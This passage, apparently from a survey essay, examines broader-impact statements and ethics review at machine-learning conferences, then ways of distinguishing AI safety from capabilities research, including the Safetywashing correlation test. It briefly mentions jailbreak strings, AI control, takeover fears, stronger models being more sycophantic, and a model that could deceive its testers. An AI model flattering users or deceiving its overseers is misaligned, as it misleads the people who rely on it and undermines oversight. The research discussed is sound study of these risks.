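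The other main argument is that impact is cumulative. TMLR observes that real-world effects often emerge from the combined progress of many papers, which makes them difficult to attribute to one. A researcher who adds one more improvement to an optimiser can describe what it does to the training loss, but she cannot reliably estimate its share of the harm done by every model that people later train, so a rule requiring such estimates would mostly produce invented ones.

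Both arguments apply equally to benefits, so a fair exemption from mentioning harms would end as soon as an author mentioned medical uses to make the work look important. Hecht and colleagues wanted something close to this, and ACL Rolling Review comes nearest to it by mentioning positive and negative applications together. NeurIPS gives examples in which authors needn't mention a remote harm, but it doesn't tell them to leave out equally remote benefits.

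### What gets lost

If every author may stay silent because her own share of the cumulative effect is small, nobody describes the total, which may be very large. Parfit's torturers could have used the same excuse. Making each author write about the whole field would be pointless, but a conference could, for example, commission a yearly review of what new training methods have made cheaper and for whom, and let authors refer to it in a sentence. None of the four venues' rules for authors provides for this, so the work is left to people outside the review process, if anyone does it.

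An author can also say some things about a general method without speculating. Suppose that a new technique lets people retrain a large language model on one gaming computer instead of a rack of expensive chips. The author has probably measured this, and it follows almost immediately that many more people can retrain a model to remove its safety training. That warning isn't boilerplate, because it would be false of most optimisers.

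A better test than directness might be whether the author can make a claim about harm that is specific to her method and supported by her results. This test would usually still exempt a generic optimiser, but not a cheaper training recipe that let far more people do some dangerous kind of training. Reviewers could apply it with the knowledge they already have, since they would only need to compare the warning with the experiments. It would miss harms that depend on facts about society, such as how border agencies treat errors. Ethics reviewers are better placed to notice those harms, but they see a paper only if somebody flags it, and a paper about a general method gives ordinary reviewers few reasons to flag it.

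## What impact statements and ethics review achieved

Whether these rules worked depends on what people wanted from them. Some wanted authors to think about consequences they had ignored. Others wanted readers to learn about risks, or hoped that researchers would change their methods and choose different projects. Reflection and disclosure don't always occur together. An author might worry for a week about her face-swapping method and then write one bland sentence about it, while another might copy an excellent paragraph on deepfakes without thinking. Most of the evidence comes from NeurIPS in 2020 and 2021, and it suggests that the rules led to a little reflection and some disclosure, but hardly any change in the research itself.

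### An hour or two of thought

*Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) reports a survey of 50 researchers, 37 of whom had submitted a paper to NeurIPS that year. Thirty-one of the 37 wrote their statements without help from anyone except their co-authors. The vast majority spent less than two hours on the task, and almost half said it was not challenging. One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels," while some others valued having to think about consequences.

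Abuhamad and Rheault recruited through mailing lists, Slack and social media, so people with strong feelings about the rule may have been more likely to answer. The reported times are still informative. Two hours is plenty to write an impact statement for a proof that bounds the error of a linear model, but an author who works on face recognition could easily spend that long reading one report on how police use it.

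In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected the impact statements from all 1,898 papers in the 2020 proceedings. They counted any statement longer than 60 words as a genuine attempt and read the 361 shorter ones to see which authors had opted out. About 10% of authors opted out. Seventy-four of the short statements were ambiguous; the figure would be 7% if none of them counted as opt-outs and 11% if all of them did. The opt-out rate was 25% for theory, 24% for optimisation and 2% for applications.

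About three-quarters of the papers on theory and optimisation included an impact statement that went beyond the "not applicable" that NeurIPS allowed. This is probably the best evidence that the impact statement requirement reached people who would otherwise have ignored societal impact, but it is weak evidence, because the count would include an author who used 70 words to explain that theoretical work does no harm.

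Most papers left out impact statements once they were no longer required. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, searched the 2021 papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and found statements in 768 of them, or 33%. They checked a dozen of the remaining papers by hand and found no missed discussions. That is a small sample, but even if the search had missed discussions in a fifth of the remaining papers, the share would still be under half. Having to fit the discussion within the page limit may explain part of the fall.

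### What readers could learn

The average impact statement in 2020 was 169 words long. Statements averaged 117 words in theory papers, 203 in applications papers, and 166 in computer vision papers, which often lead to surveillance patents.

The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. Some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on this analysis. GPT-3 was about as general as any machine learning product at the time, so authors can find impacts to discuss even when their work is general. But OpenAI could study a finished model, while the inventor of an optimiser has to guess what models other people will train with it.

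Authors tended to write more about benefits than harms in their impact statements. Ashurst and colleagues found an average of 4.6 synonyms for "positive" and 3.6 for "negative" in each statement. They call this a crude measure, since an author who mentions healthcare may not add that helping patients is good. Across all the statements, the word "medical" appeared 238 times and "surveillance" 79 times.

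Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos had already read a sample of 300 of these statements closely. Ashurst and colleagues report that the most common themes were bias (24%), robustness and reliability (21%) and privacy (19%), while only 6% of the statements dealt with labour. Some authors left out harms or said there were none, and others discussed only the effects on their own technical field. Readers can learn from such statements which risks the field already recognises, but often little about the paper itself.

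The 2021 statements reveal more about purpose neutrality. Liu and colleagues read a random sample of 231. In 33, authors described how malicious people might use their work, and in 41, authors warned against using it outside the conditions they had designed it for. Some told practitioners to take care without explaining how, or left the problem to future research. In 18, they wrote that theoretical work has no societal impact. In a paper on clustering, which sorts data into groups, the researchers acknowledged that such methods can raise fairness and privacy problems but expected their own work to add no new ones.

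These are versions of the arguments from intervening choice and small contribution. By asking about harm, NeurIPS got some researchers to publish arguments they had usually left unstated, so others can now examine them. Liu and colleagues worry that this may backfire, because researchers who explain why the consequences are beyond their control may come to believe it more firmly. That is plausible, but the statements alone can't show whether it happens.

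There is much less evidence on the newer rules. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many ICML authors use the conference's stock sentence. A count by subject would be especially useful. The exemption would be working roughly as its defenders hope if 90% of optimisation papers but only 10% of face-recognition papers used the sentence, whereas the requirement would be hard to defend if both figures were 90%. At NeurIPS, authors can answer yes to the 2026 question about impacts and still mention no harm, as the paper on detecting very small objects did.

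Software might catch some of these omissions. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) tested a language model that checked papers against the NeurIPS checklist, using 234 papers that authors had volunteered. A program like this could flag an answer that lists only benefits. But authors can also ask a language model to write the answer, which might improve disclosure while removing what little reflection there was.

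### What ethics reviewers caught

NeurIPS began ethics review in 2020 and that year consulted ethics specialists only about flagged papers that were otherwise strong. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that 13 papers went to the specialists. NeurIPS rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised their impact statements or removed problematic datasets. Liu and colleagues write that NeurIPS could not reject a paper solely on ethical grounds in 2020, which is hard to reconcile with the four rejections unless the committee also had other reasons.

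In 2021 the conference sent flagged papers to ethics reviewers whatever their technical merit. Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021), in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, report that NeurIPS accepted eight papers on ethical conditions, all of which eventually appeared, and rejected one. The number of flagged papers has since more than tripled, partly because the conference has grown:

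| Year | Submissions | Papers flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 | 2.9% |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 | 4.4% |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 | 3.8% |
| 2024 | 17,491 | 958 | 5.5% |

The numbers from 2022 onwards include a separate track for datasets and benchmarks. The flag rate depends on the review form and the reviewers as well as on the papers. NeurIPS (2023) interpreted that year's lower rate as a sign that researchers were treating ethics more seriously, but the review form had also changed. In 2022, reviewers flagged 80 main-track papers without naming an area of concern, and from 2023 they had to name one. Without those 80 papers, the main track's rate rose from 2.7% in 2022 to 3.2% in 2023. NeurIPS (2024) published a higher rate a year later, which by the same reasoning would suggest that researchers were no longer treating ethics more seriously.

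The later figures also omit outcomes. NeurIPS (2025) lists 641 ethics reviewers for 21,575 submissions, but not how many papers they reviewed. The ethics chairs of ACL, the main association for research on language processing, did publish outcomes in ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024). Reviewers flagged 391 papers, of which 75 needed a full ethics review, and the committee recommended rejecting four.

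Chance partly determines which papers get an ethics review. In a 2021 experiment, NeurIPS gave 882 papers to two independent committees. One committee flagged 23 for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. If the committees had flagged papers at random, the expected overlap would have been 23 × 22 / 882, or about 0.6, so their choices were not purely random. But when one committee flagged a paper, there was only about a one in seven chance that the other did too.

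Ethics reviewers agreed more often once they had a paper to review. Among papers with two ethics reviews, both reviewers saw an issue in roughly 39%, neither did in 35%, and they disagreed in 26%. The process was therefore weakest at choosing which papers to review. Bengio and colleagues found that some reviewers had flagged papers simply because they disliked them, and the programme chairs ran late keyword searches to find papers on surveillance and face generation that everyone had missed. Such searches can find papers about facial recognition, but not papers about general methods that make it cheaper.

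Most flags also concerned something other than how a method might be used. In the main track in 2023, reviewers flagged 122 papers for bias and 91 for privacy and security, compared with 76 for inappropriate applications and impact. The datasets track had a higher rate of ethical problems. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports that 31 of the 81 papers flagged there had confirmed issues, 25 of them serious and four severe enough for the ethics chairs to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance. The concerns included consent, privacy and the collection of data from websites. A reviewer can judge whether researchers used people's photographs without permission without having to predict how anyone will use the work.

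### The charge of policing

GeekWire reports that Pedro Domingos, an emeritus professor of computer science at the University of Washington, accused NeurIPS of "policing the perceived ethics of technical papers". He also asked how the conference would guard against reviewers' ideological biases. In a 2020 essay for The Spectator Australia, he complained that even a paper on speeding up an algorithm now needed a section on its social good and evil.

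He was wrong about that last detail, since researchers could opt out for such papers, and about a quarter of those in optimisation did. Bengio and colleagues wrote the following year that their goal was to prompt reflection and "not to police submissions". Consistent with that goal, only one of 9,122 submissions was rejected on ethical grounds. NeurIPS (2024) likewise reserved rejection for gross violations of its code and invited authors to revise and resubmit.

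Ethics review may have had effects beyond formal rejections. NeurIPS accepted 25.6% of all papers in 2021 but only 16% of flagged ones. At the overall rate, about 68 of the 265 flagged papers would have been accepted, instead of about 42. Reviewers may have marked down papers that made them uneasy, as Domingos feared. But they also flagged papers they already considered poor, and authors withdrew flagged papers more often, so the flags may have caused little or none of the difference.

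Domingos's concern about consistency was also reasonable, although he raised it before these numbers existed. When the selection of papers depends so heavily on who reads them, bias can easily affect the result. But politically neutral reviewers who were confused about the instructions could produce the same inconsistency, and there is good evidence of confusion. In 2022 the ethics chairs re-examined 115 papers that reviewers had flagged without naming a specific issue, and found no apparent problem with 103 of them.

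A conference can also object to a paper without suppressing it. In 2015 the networking conference SIGCOMM accepted a study of internet censorship based on data gathered through thousands of people's browsers without their knowledge. The committee published the paper with a statement of its ethical concerns at the top. This is close to what Hecht and colleagues wanted, and it answers much of the worry about policing. However, it doesn't help the people whose browsers the researchers used.

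### Why frankness doesn't pay

Suppose an author admits that her new tracking method would help police follow protesters. A reviewer may flag the paper, and two ethics reviewers may ask her to say more. If she instead writes something vague about privacy, probably nobody will comment, and if somebody does, she can fix it later. Of the 96 ethics reviews from 2021 that Liu and colleagues read, 64 recommended adding material and only six recommended removing any. More than three-quarters of the NeurIPS authors in Abuhamad and Rheault's survey believed that reviewers ignored the statements altogether.

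Authors may also lack the training to write better impact statements. Some survey respondents did not feel qualified to discuss the broader impact of their work. Jessica Hullman finds a contradiction in the usual answer that authors know their own work best. She argues that if the consequences are so hard to see that they need careful thought, people who have never considered them are unlikely to describe them well.

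She proposes that authors discuss impact in their review of related work by citing existing criticism of similar technology, adding their own views only where the critics left a gap. Critics have less reason than authors to play down harms, and researchers already know how to summarise a literature. Many researchers also write the related work review early, when they might still change something. Hecht and colleagues had wanted references too, but to support the author's own claims.

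A commenter on her post predicted that authors would grab any critical paper they could find before the deadline, then copy the same few citations from one another for years. The commenter thought compulsory citations could reward bad research, whereas an empty statement only wastes time. Hullman replied that researchers doing low-risk work could presumably still skip the subject. Her proposal seems well suited to face recognition and language models, which have attracted a lot of criticism. The designer of an optimiser would find much less to cite and might end up with the boilerplate the commenter predicted.

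The same commenter suggested exempting a random half of NeurIPS papers from the requirement and checking a year later whether the exempted papers had worse effects. A year is probably too short to observe harm, and one paper's contribution to it would be hard to measure. But the organisers could check whether authors in the two groups released their code with different safeguards or chose different topics for their next papers. This would show whether the requirement changed research better than any analysis of the impact statements could.

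### Review before the research begins

Researchers have usually finished their research by the time they submit a paper. Only 26 of the 231 statements from 2021 proposed a way to reduce harm, and just five described one that the authors had already put into practice. One of these five addressed the energy needed to train transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models, by offering an approximation that took much less computation.

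Ethics reviewers got some authors to change their papers. Authors replied to 56 of the 96 reviews in the sample and were always willing to accept at least some suggestions. One group agreed to replace 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset that its creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons, and explained that they had used it only because an earlier paper had. The sample probably makes authors look more cooperative than they were, because it leaves out 215 rejected papers whose reviews were not public. Across all 452 ethics reviews that year, authors replied to 31%.

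A few of the papers presented general methods. One ethics reviewer called a submission a very "upstream" contribution, but still wanted some discussion of its possible applications. A second reviewer complained that the authors had largely ignored the negative implications. The authors disputed this, then promised to discuss social robotics and surveillance. They could evidently name specific uses of a general method when asked, although naming surveillance didn't require them to change the method.

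The one paper that NeurIPS rejected on ethical grounds in 2021 shows why the timing of ethics review matters. The chairs decided that the authors could not realistically make the necessary changes before the deadline for final versions. Suppose a team has spent a year collecting photographs of 50,000 people without asking them. A reviewer who objects at that point can only ask the team to discard the photographs or add a paragraph about consent. If someone had objected before the collection began, the team could have written a consent form.

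At Stanford University, a board reviews the ethics of projects before researchers receive their funding. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021), by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, describes the board and argues that researchers should consider effects on society before they settle on their data, models and evaluation methods. The board is meant to cover every relevant project, including those whose leaders would never seek ethical advice. Luccioni and colleagues report that Stanford, Microsoft and DeepMind all cited NeurIPS's ethics review as an impetus for their own. If so, NeurIPS may have changed more research by prompting other reviews than through its own decisions, though this account comes from people who ran the NeurIPS process.

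Asking researchers about risks early does not by itself ensure that they consider effects on society. Prunkl and colleagues describe an experiment in which British nanoscientists had to list the risks of their projects when they applied for a grant. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety and did not discuss future effects on society. Some later said they had felt "out of their depth". The applicants who considered larger effects had brought in specialists from other fields.

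Early review would also help less with an optimiser than with a collection of photographs, because the optimiser's designer can't foresee most of its uses at any stage. But a board could still ask whether the designer is trying to make training cheaper for a student with $100 or for a company with $10 million. The answer affects who benefits from the method, and the designer can change her plans much more easily before running the experiments.

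## Whether safety research can be told apart from capabilities research

People who work on AI safety often ask about a project's effects before it starts. They distinguish safety research, which aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, from capabilities research, which lets those systems do more, or do it better or more cheaply. Purpose neutrality would let an author publish an optimiser without considering its effects, but anyone who uses the distinction has to guess at those effects and may conclude that a general method should stay unpublished. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, kept its mathematical work on the theory of agents secret because its researchers thought the work might help others build more capable systems.

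The label "safety" also brings money and influence. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) points out that the boundaries of a field affect who counts as an expert and whose concerns reach policymakers. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named for the practice of presenting ordinary capabilities progress as safety progress. According to the paper, companies do this for public relations and researchers to win grants, and people also tend to assume that anything a famous safety team publishes is about safety.

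Four kinds of research make good test cases, because safety researchers do all of them and each might also help to build more capable systems. In training from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give more of the kind they prefer. Interpretability is the study of the computations inside a model. Robustness research is about keeping a system working when its inputs are unusual or deliberately chosen to make it fail. Scalable oversight covers ways for people to supervise a system that knows more than they do, for instance by having two copies of it debate an answer in front of a human judge.

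### Sorting by aim

The simplest way to draw the line is by the researchers' aims. Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend a definition of this kind, under which a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They think many safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, but in practice reserve the term for work on catastrophes that future systems might cause. Under the definition, work on biased hiring software or surveillance also counts as safety research.

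AI safety and AI ethics researchers rarely work together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences. They sorted the papers by keyword and found that 83% of collaborations were between authors from the same group. About 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the groups.

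All four test cases count as safety research by this definition if the people doing them want to reduce harm. But different teams can do the same work with different aims. Suppose one team uses human feedback to stop a chatbot from giving dangerous medical advice, while another uses the same code and volunteers to make the chatbot more pleasant so that more people subscribe. The resulting models could be identical, yet only the first team's work would count as safety research. The NeurIPS ban on research whose primary goal is lethality has the same weakness.

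This objection is weak against Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who want to settle what belongs in the field of AI safety, because their definition allows a project to be capabilities research as well. It is much stronger against a funder who hopes to avoid speeding up AI but checks only whether applicants mean well.

### Sorting by the property under study

A funder could look instead at what a project measures. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) describes two differences between mainstream AI research and alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals or follow the instructions that their developers intend. Mainstream researchers show that a system can do something, while alignment researchers have to show that it won't do something even when people push it to. Mainstream researchers also care mostly about average performance, while alignment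 researchers care about the worst case. A model that properly handles 99.9% of a million daily requests still fails a thousand times a day, and its safety depends heavily on what happens in those cases.

By this test, some alignment research looks rather mainstream. In a pilot study, Navaie read ten alignment papers and found that four reported worst-case or adversarial results and none cited an independent check of its main claim. The finding is only suggestive, because he coded the papers alone and the sample was so small that the true share reporting worst-case results could be anywhere from 17% to 69%.

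The AI researcher Richard Ngo also favours the worst case as a criterion, but he adds a second one. He thinks that alignment and capability are primarily properties of AI systems, and that applying the words to research causes problems. Great discoveries tend to be useful in several areas. Early physicists who studied the motions of the stars arrived at laws that also govern objects on Earth, and a real advance in understanding neural networks would probably have many uses too. Safety researchers also disagree about which effects are good, because they disagree about how hard alignment is. Most machine-learning research improves performance on some narrow task, so Ngo calls it applications research and puts it in neither category.

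Since he expects people to go on using the words anyway, he offers new definitions. One axis runs from average-case to worst-case behaviour. The other runs from engineering, through the science of how models behave, to the science of how they think. Here are his examples:

| | Average case | In between | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Scaling up models | Training from human feedback | Adversarial robustness |
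| Science of behaviour | Science of optimisation | Scalable oversight | AI control |
| Science of cognition | Concept-based interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations |

AI control means preventing a model from doing harm even if it has harmful goals, and agent foundations is the mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out, step by step, how a network arrives at its output. Ngo places research on a chart, with alignment research near the bottom right corner, capabilities research near the top left, and a spectrum between them. On this chart, training from human feedback is closer to capabilities research than mechanistic interpretability is. He admits the exact positions are subjective.

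A funder can use this scheme before anyone has results, which is its great advantage. Ngo compares safety to computer security. Ideally every programmer would write secure code, but security requires different skills and usually suffers unless some team makes it a priority. The same is plausibly true of preventing rare failures in AI systems.

But a project's position in the table doesn't determine its effects. Ngo himself mentions that people may use interpretability to make a model behave more capably, by altering its internal activity directly. Customers may also need worst-case robustness before they will buy a product. A company can't sell a driverless car that fails once a week, however well it drives on average, and armies want reliable networks too, as the Defense Department's calls for research showed.

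### Sorting by the balance of effects

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) proposes looking directly at the effects of research. A researcher trying to improve a model's score on some measure of safety might raise that score alone, or might also raise the model's general capabilities, such as its accuracy and reasoning on typical tasks. The paper calls this increase in capabilities a capability externality, because it is a side effect of the safety work. A more capable model may avoid accidents that a weaker one would cause, but it may also do more damage if someone misuses it.

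Safety and capabilities often improve together. Pretraining makes models more accurate and also improves several measures of robustness. A model can become more truthful by becoming more honest or by gaining more correct beliefs, and the second is hard to distinguish from ordinary capabilities progress. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore want researchers to measure both safety and capabilities. For example, a researcher with a new method for detecting anomalies, meaning inputs unlike anything in the training data, should report how well it detects them and whether it also raises accuracy on a benchmark such as ImageNet. More accurate image classifiers tend to detect anomalies better anyway, so only an improvement beyond that trend shows that the method helped safety specifically.

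This is a small-scale version of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls differential technological development. He argued that people who can't stop technology can still influence the order in which technologies arrive, by speeding up protective ones and slowing down dangerous ones. A vaccine may prevent a pandemic if it arrives a year before an engineered virus, but if it arrives a year after, millions may already have died. Hendrycks and Mazeika take only the advice about speeding up protective technologies and apply it to safety researchers. They expect others to keep advancing capabilities, and want safety to improve faster than it otherwise would.

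Measuring both effects doesn't settle whether a project lowers risk. Imagine a project to build a filter against malicious requests and another to develop a new training method. Each raises safety by 3 units, but the filter raises capabilities by 1 unit and the training method raises them by 4. Let λ be the risk that a unit of capability adds, divided by the risk that a unit of safety removes. If ΔS and ΔC are the changes in safety and capabilities, the total reduction in risk is

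ΔS − λ × ΔC

For the filter this comes to 3 − λ, and for the training method to 3 − 4λ.

| λ | Filter | Training method |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 3.25 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 2.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 |

Someone who thinks a unit of capability does half as much harm as a unit of safety does good should welcome both projects. Someone who thinks the harm equals the good should fund the filter and oppose the training method. If more capable systems make the world safer on balance, λ is negative and the training method is the better project. The measurements are the same in every row, so people who agree on all of them can still disagree about whether the training method should exist.

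Hendrycks and Mazeika loosely describe their goal as improving a "safety-capabilities ratio". Here the ratios would be 3 and 0.75, but a ratio doesn't measure the size of a project's effects. A small project that adds 0.3 units of safety and 0.05 of capabilities has a ratio of 6, but when λ is 0.5 it lowers risk by only 0.275, about a ninth as much as the filter. Their more cautious advice, to avoid capability externalities altogether, is easier to defend. If ΔC is zero, λ drops out of the calculation, so optimists and pessimists about AI can support the same project.

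One objection they answer is that some safety problems appear only in more capable systems, so safety researchers must build such systems to study them. They reply that there is plenty of neglected safety work to do in the meantime, and that other people will build the stronger systems anyway. This seems right about the last few years, when capabilities research has had plenty of attention. Leaving that work to others does mean that safety researchers depend on companies for access to the models they want to study.

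In the same paper, Hendrycks and Mazeika criticise people who expect every safety project to link directly to a particular failure, because accidents in complicated systems have many indirect causes, such as tired operators or competition between firms. But accuracy on ImageNet captures only a method's direct effect on a model. If a cheap safety filter leads a hesitant bank to replace its staff with chatbots, the bank's customers may face new risks even if no model becomes more capable. A method could also have good indirect effects, for example by making safety features so cheap that no company has an excuse to leave them out.

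### Whether human feedback makes models more capable

Training from human feedback is the most disputed of the four cases. Hendrycks and Mazeika criticize it because users prefer smarter models. If people rate answers to questions about history, chemistry and computer code, they will mostly choose the correct ones, and a model that learns to produce what they choose becomes good at those subjects. Developers already used people's choices to improve search engines and translation systems, and few would have called that safety research.

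Supporters can reply that the model had already learned the chemistry. A model fresh from pretraining may have absorbed from medical texts whether two drugs are safe together, yet respond to that question with three more, because on web forums one question often follows another. After training from human feedback, it answers. This training changes little if capability means what an expert could already have got out of the model with enough effort, but it makes the model far more capable if capability means what an ordinary person gets by asking. Much of the disagreement seems to depend on which definition people have in mind. The second is usually more relevant for forecasting effects on the world, since customers, investors and fraudsters all care about what they can get a model to do.

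The capability externality is therefore hard to deny. Ngo says this kind of training made language models both more obedient and better at carrying out tasks coherently. But λ still matters. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique, has defended the research, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks alignment is extremely difficult, considers most existing alignment research useless or harmful. They could agree on everything the training does to a model and still disagree about whether inventing it was a good idea. A supporter might add that companies would soon have found some way to make models follow instructions, because it is so profitable, but this argument, like others from replaceability, reduces the inventors' credit as well as their blame.

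Hendrycks and Mazeika would have researchers model deeper human values, such as friendship and knowledge, instead of the answers people prefer. This may still be hard to separate from capabilities research, even though it sounds less likely to make a model generally smarter. Hendrycks had already helped to create the ETHICS benchmark, which tests whether models recognise everyday moral considerations. When he and his colleagues later compared many models for *Safetywashing*, they found that ETHICS scores rose with general capability about as closely as scores on some ordinary knowledge tests do. A smarter model is better at predicting what people consider wrong, whether or not it acts on that knowledge.

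### The correlation test

Ren and colleagues think verbal arguments like these are a poor guide. They propose a three-step statistical test of whether a safety benchmark measures anything other than general capability.

1. Collect the scores of many models on many ordinary benchmarks, and arrange them in a table B with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Rescale every column to have mean 0 and variance 1, so that no benchmark counts for more because of its units.
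2. Find the single weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most. Statisticians call its list of weights the first principal component, PC₁. Multiplying a model's row by these weights gives its capabilities score, (B · PC₁)ᵢ for model i.
3. Give the same models a safety benchmark, and compute how closely their order on it matches their order by capabilities score.

The main analysis covered 26 chat models and 12 ordinary benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. One component accounted for about 71% of the variation in results, so a model that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others. Scores on this component ranged from 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B, a large model by the French company Mistral, to −7.56 for a very small model by Alibaba.

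The third step uses Spearman's rank correlation. With n models and no ties, it is

1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for capability and 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 for safety. Four of the differences are 1 and one is 0, so Σ d² is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. If the orders were identical it would be 100%, and if one were the exact reverse of the other it would be −100%.

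For comparison, the ordinary benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low. These are some of their results, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer:

| Area | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | MT-Bench (conversations) | 78.7% |
| Human preferences | Chatbot Arena (users' votes) | 62.1% |
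| Scalable oversight | GPQA (graduate-level science) | 77.7% |
| Scalable oversight | QuALITY (long texts) | 88.8% |
| Robustness | ANLI (questions that fooled older models) | 81.5% |
| Robustness | GCG (computed strings that unlock harmful answers) | −28.4% |
| Robustness, images | ImageNet-A (naturally confusing photographs) | 97.9% |
| Robustness, images | PGD (tiny computed changes to pictures) | −41.8% |

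They did not test interpretability, because it had no well-established benchmark. For the image models, they measured capability by accuracy on ImageNet.

About half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capabilities. On robustness, more capable models mostly did better on collections of difficult examples, but not against attacks that a computer designs to break a model. Some safety scores were negatively correlated with capability. Stronger models were more sycophantic, meaning they more often gave the answer the user seemed to want (−66.8%), and they knew more that could help someone make a biological weapon (−87.5%). These two results are the most useful warning in the study, because developers can't expect either problem to disappear as models get better.

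All of these numbers come from models that date from 2024 or earlier and are much weaker than today's. A correlation describes a particular collection of models, so it can change when developers train new ones differently. Ren and colleagues suggest that ANLI and ImageNet-A may once have measured something distinct from general capability and then stopped doing so. Resistance to computed attacks could also have become correlated with general capability since then, for instance if the companies with the strongest models also put the most work into blocking attacks.

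### What a high correlation leaves open

A high correlation with capabilities doesn't show that research aimed at the benchmark was useless. For example, five models might have safety scores of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, in the same order as their capabilities. If a researcher invents a technique that adds 15 points to each score and changes nothing else, every model becomes safer without becoming more capable, which is exactly what Hendrycks and Mazeika hope for. But the correlation stays at 100%, because it depends on how the models compare with one another, and the technique improved them all equally.

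Safety research might itself have caused the correlation between safety and capability. If only rich companies can afford a safety technique, and those companies also train the most capable models, safety will rise with capability because the technique works. Ren and colleagues accept something close to this. They count it as a kind of success when a widely adopted technique makes robustness improve along with capabilities, because other researchers can then move on to another problem.

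Their analysis of calibration shows unusually clearly how comparing models differs from improving one. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. A common measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. For yes-or-no outcomes, it is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the result, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The score is the sum of two parts, one for bad calibration and one that shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%.

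Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always assigns its answers 60% confidence. Its calibration error is zero, and its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. A second model is right 95% of the time but always assigns 100% confidence. Its Brier score is better, at 0.05, even though its calibration is worse. Ranking different models by Brier score therefore mostly ranks them by accuracy, and the score's correlation with accuracy was 95.5% for language models. But the Brier score can be useful for comparing ways of calibrating a single model, because accuracy may hardly change between them.

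Ren and colleagues would still avoid the Brier score. They expect that once a measure becomes popular, people will forget to hold the model constant and will report a bigger model's better score. They saw this happen in research on blurred and damaged images, where early papers corrected for capability and later ones stopped. Measuring only calibration error, which had a correlation of only about 20% with accuracy, avoids this problem. This is sensible advice about designing benchmarks, but it gives no reason to dismiss what somebody learned with an older one.

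They also advise safety researchers to leave problems that bigger models will solve anyway. Whether this is good advice depends on how long people have to wait. If larger models will halve the rate of invented drug doses in two years, a technique that halves it today still protects patients in the meantime. A rank correlation also doesn't measure how much safety improves. Safety scores that rise from 10% to 12% as models grow can correlate perfectly with capability while nearly all of the problem remains unsolved, so the researchers also look at the slope of the relationship.

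The test is least informative about scalable oversight. GPQA is a set of hard science questions, so stronger models do better on it. Researchers in scalable oversight mainly want to know how much better a person judges the answers with help than without. If a judge without scientific training picks the right answer 50% of the time alone and 70% of the time after watching two models debate, the relevant result is the 20-point improvement, not the models' own GPQA scores. Ren and colleagues are right that much published work reports the models' scores, but the solution is to report the judge's improvement instead. Better oversight might still advance capabilities. Ngo mentions a project in which language models acting as critics found hundreds of mistakes in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless, and developers can use the corrected data to train a stronger model.

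A low correlation with capabilities also does not make a benchmark good, as the researchers acknowledge. A benchmark that assigned scores at random would have almost no such correlation.

### Safety according to whom

Weighing safety against capabilities assumes that people agree on what counts as safety. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, argue that this assumption is often false. They distinguish three ideals that researchers call alignment. Some researchers want a system to reliably carry out the tasks people give it. Others want it to avoid worsening social problems such as prejudice or misinformation. A third group fears that future systems will pursue their own goals and take power from people, and wants above all to prevent that.

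The same improvement can reduce one risk and increase another. Language models sometimes "hallucinate", or state invented things as facts. Someone worried about misinformation would welcome any method that makes this rarer. Someone worried about an AI takeover may not, because a model with a more accurate picture of its situation could be better at deceiving the people who test it. If the first person assigns the method 3 units of safety and the second assigns it −1, calculating its effect on capabilities won't resolve their disagreement.

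One objection is that the ideals rarely conflict. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński concede that some projects, such as removing dangerous or prejudiced material from training data, serve several ideals, but say they have found no good argument that this is typical. They haven't shown that conflict is typical either. They suggest measuring how often reducing hallucinations increases abilities a model would need for deception, which implies that nobody yet knows. Their examples show that the ideals can conflict, which is enough to make the statement "this method improves alignment" ambiguous.

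### Choosing with a blurred line

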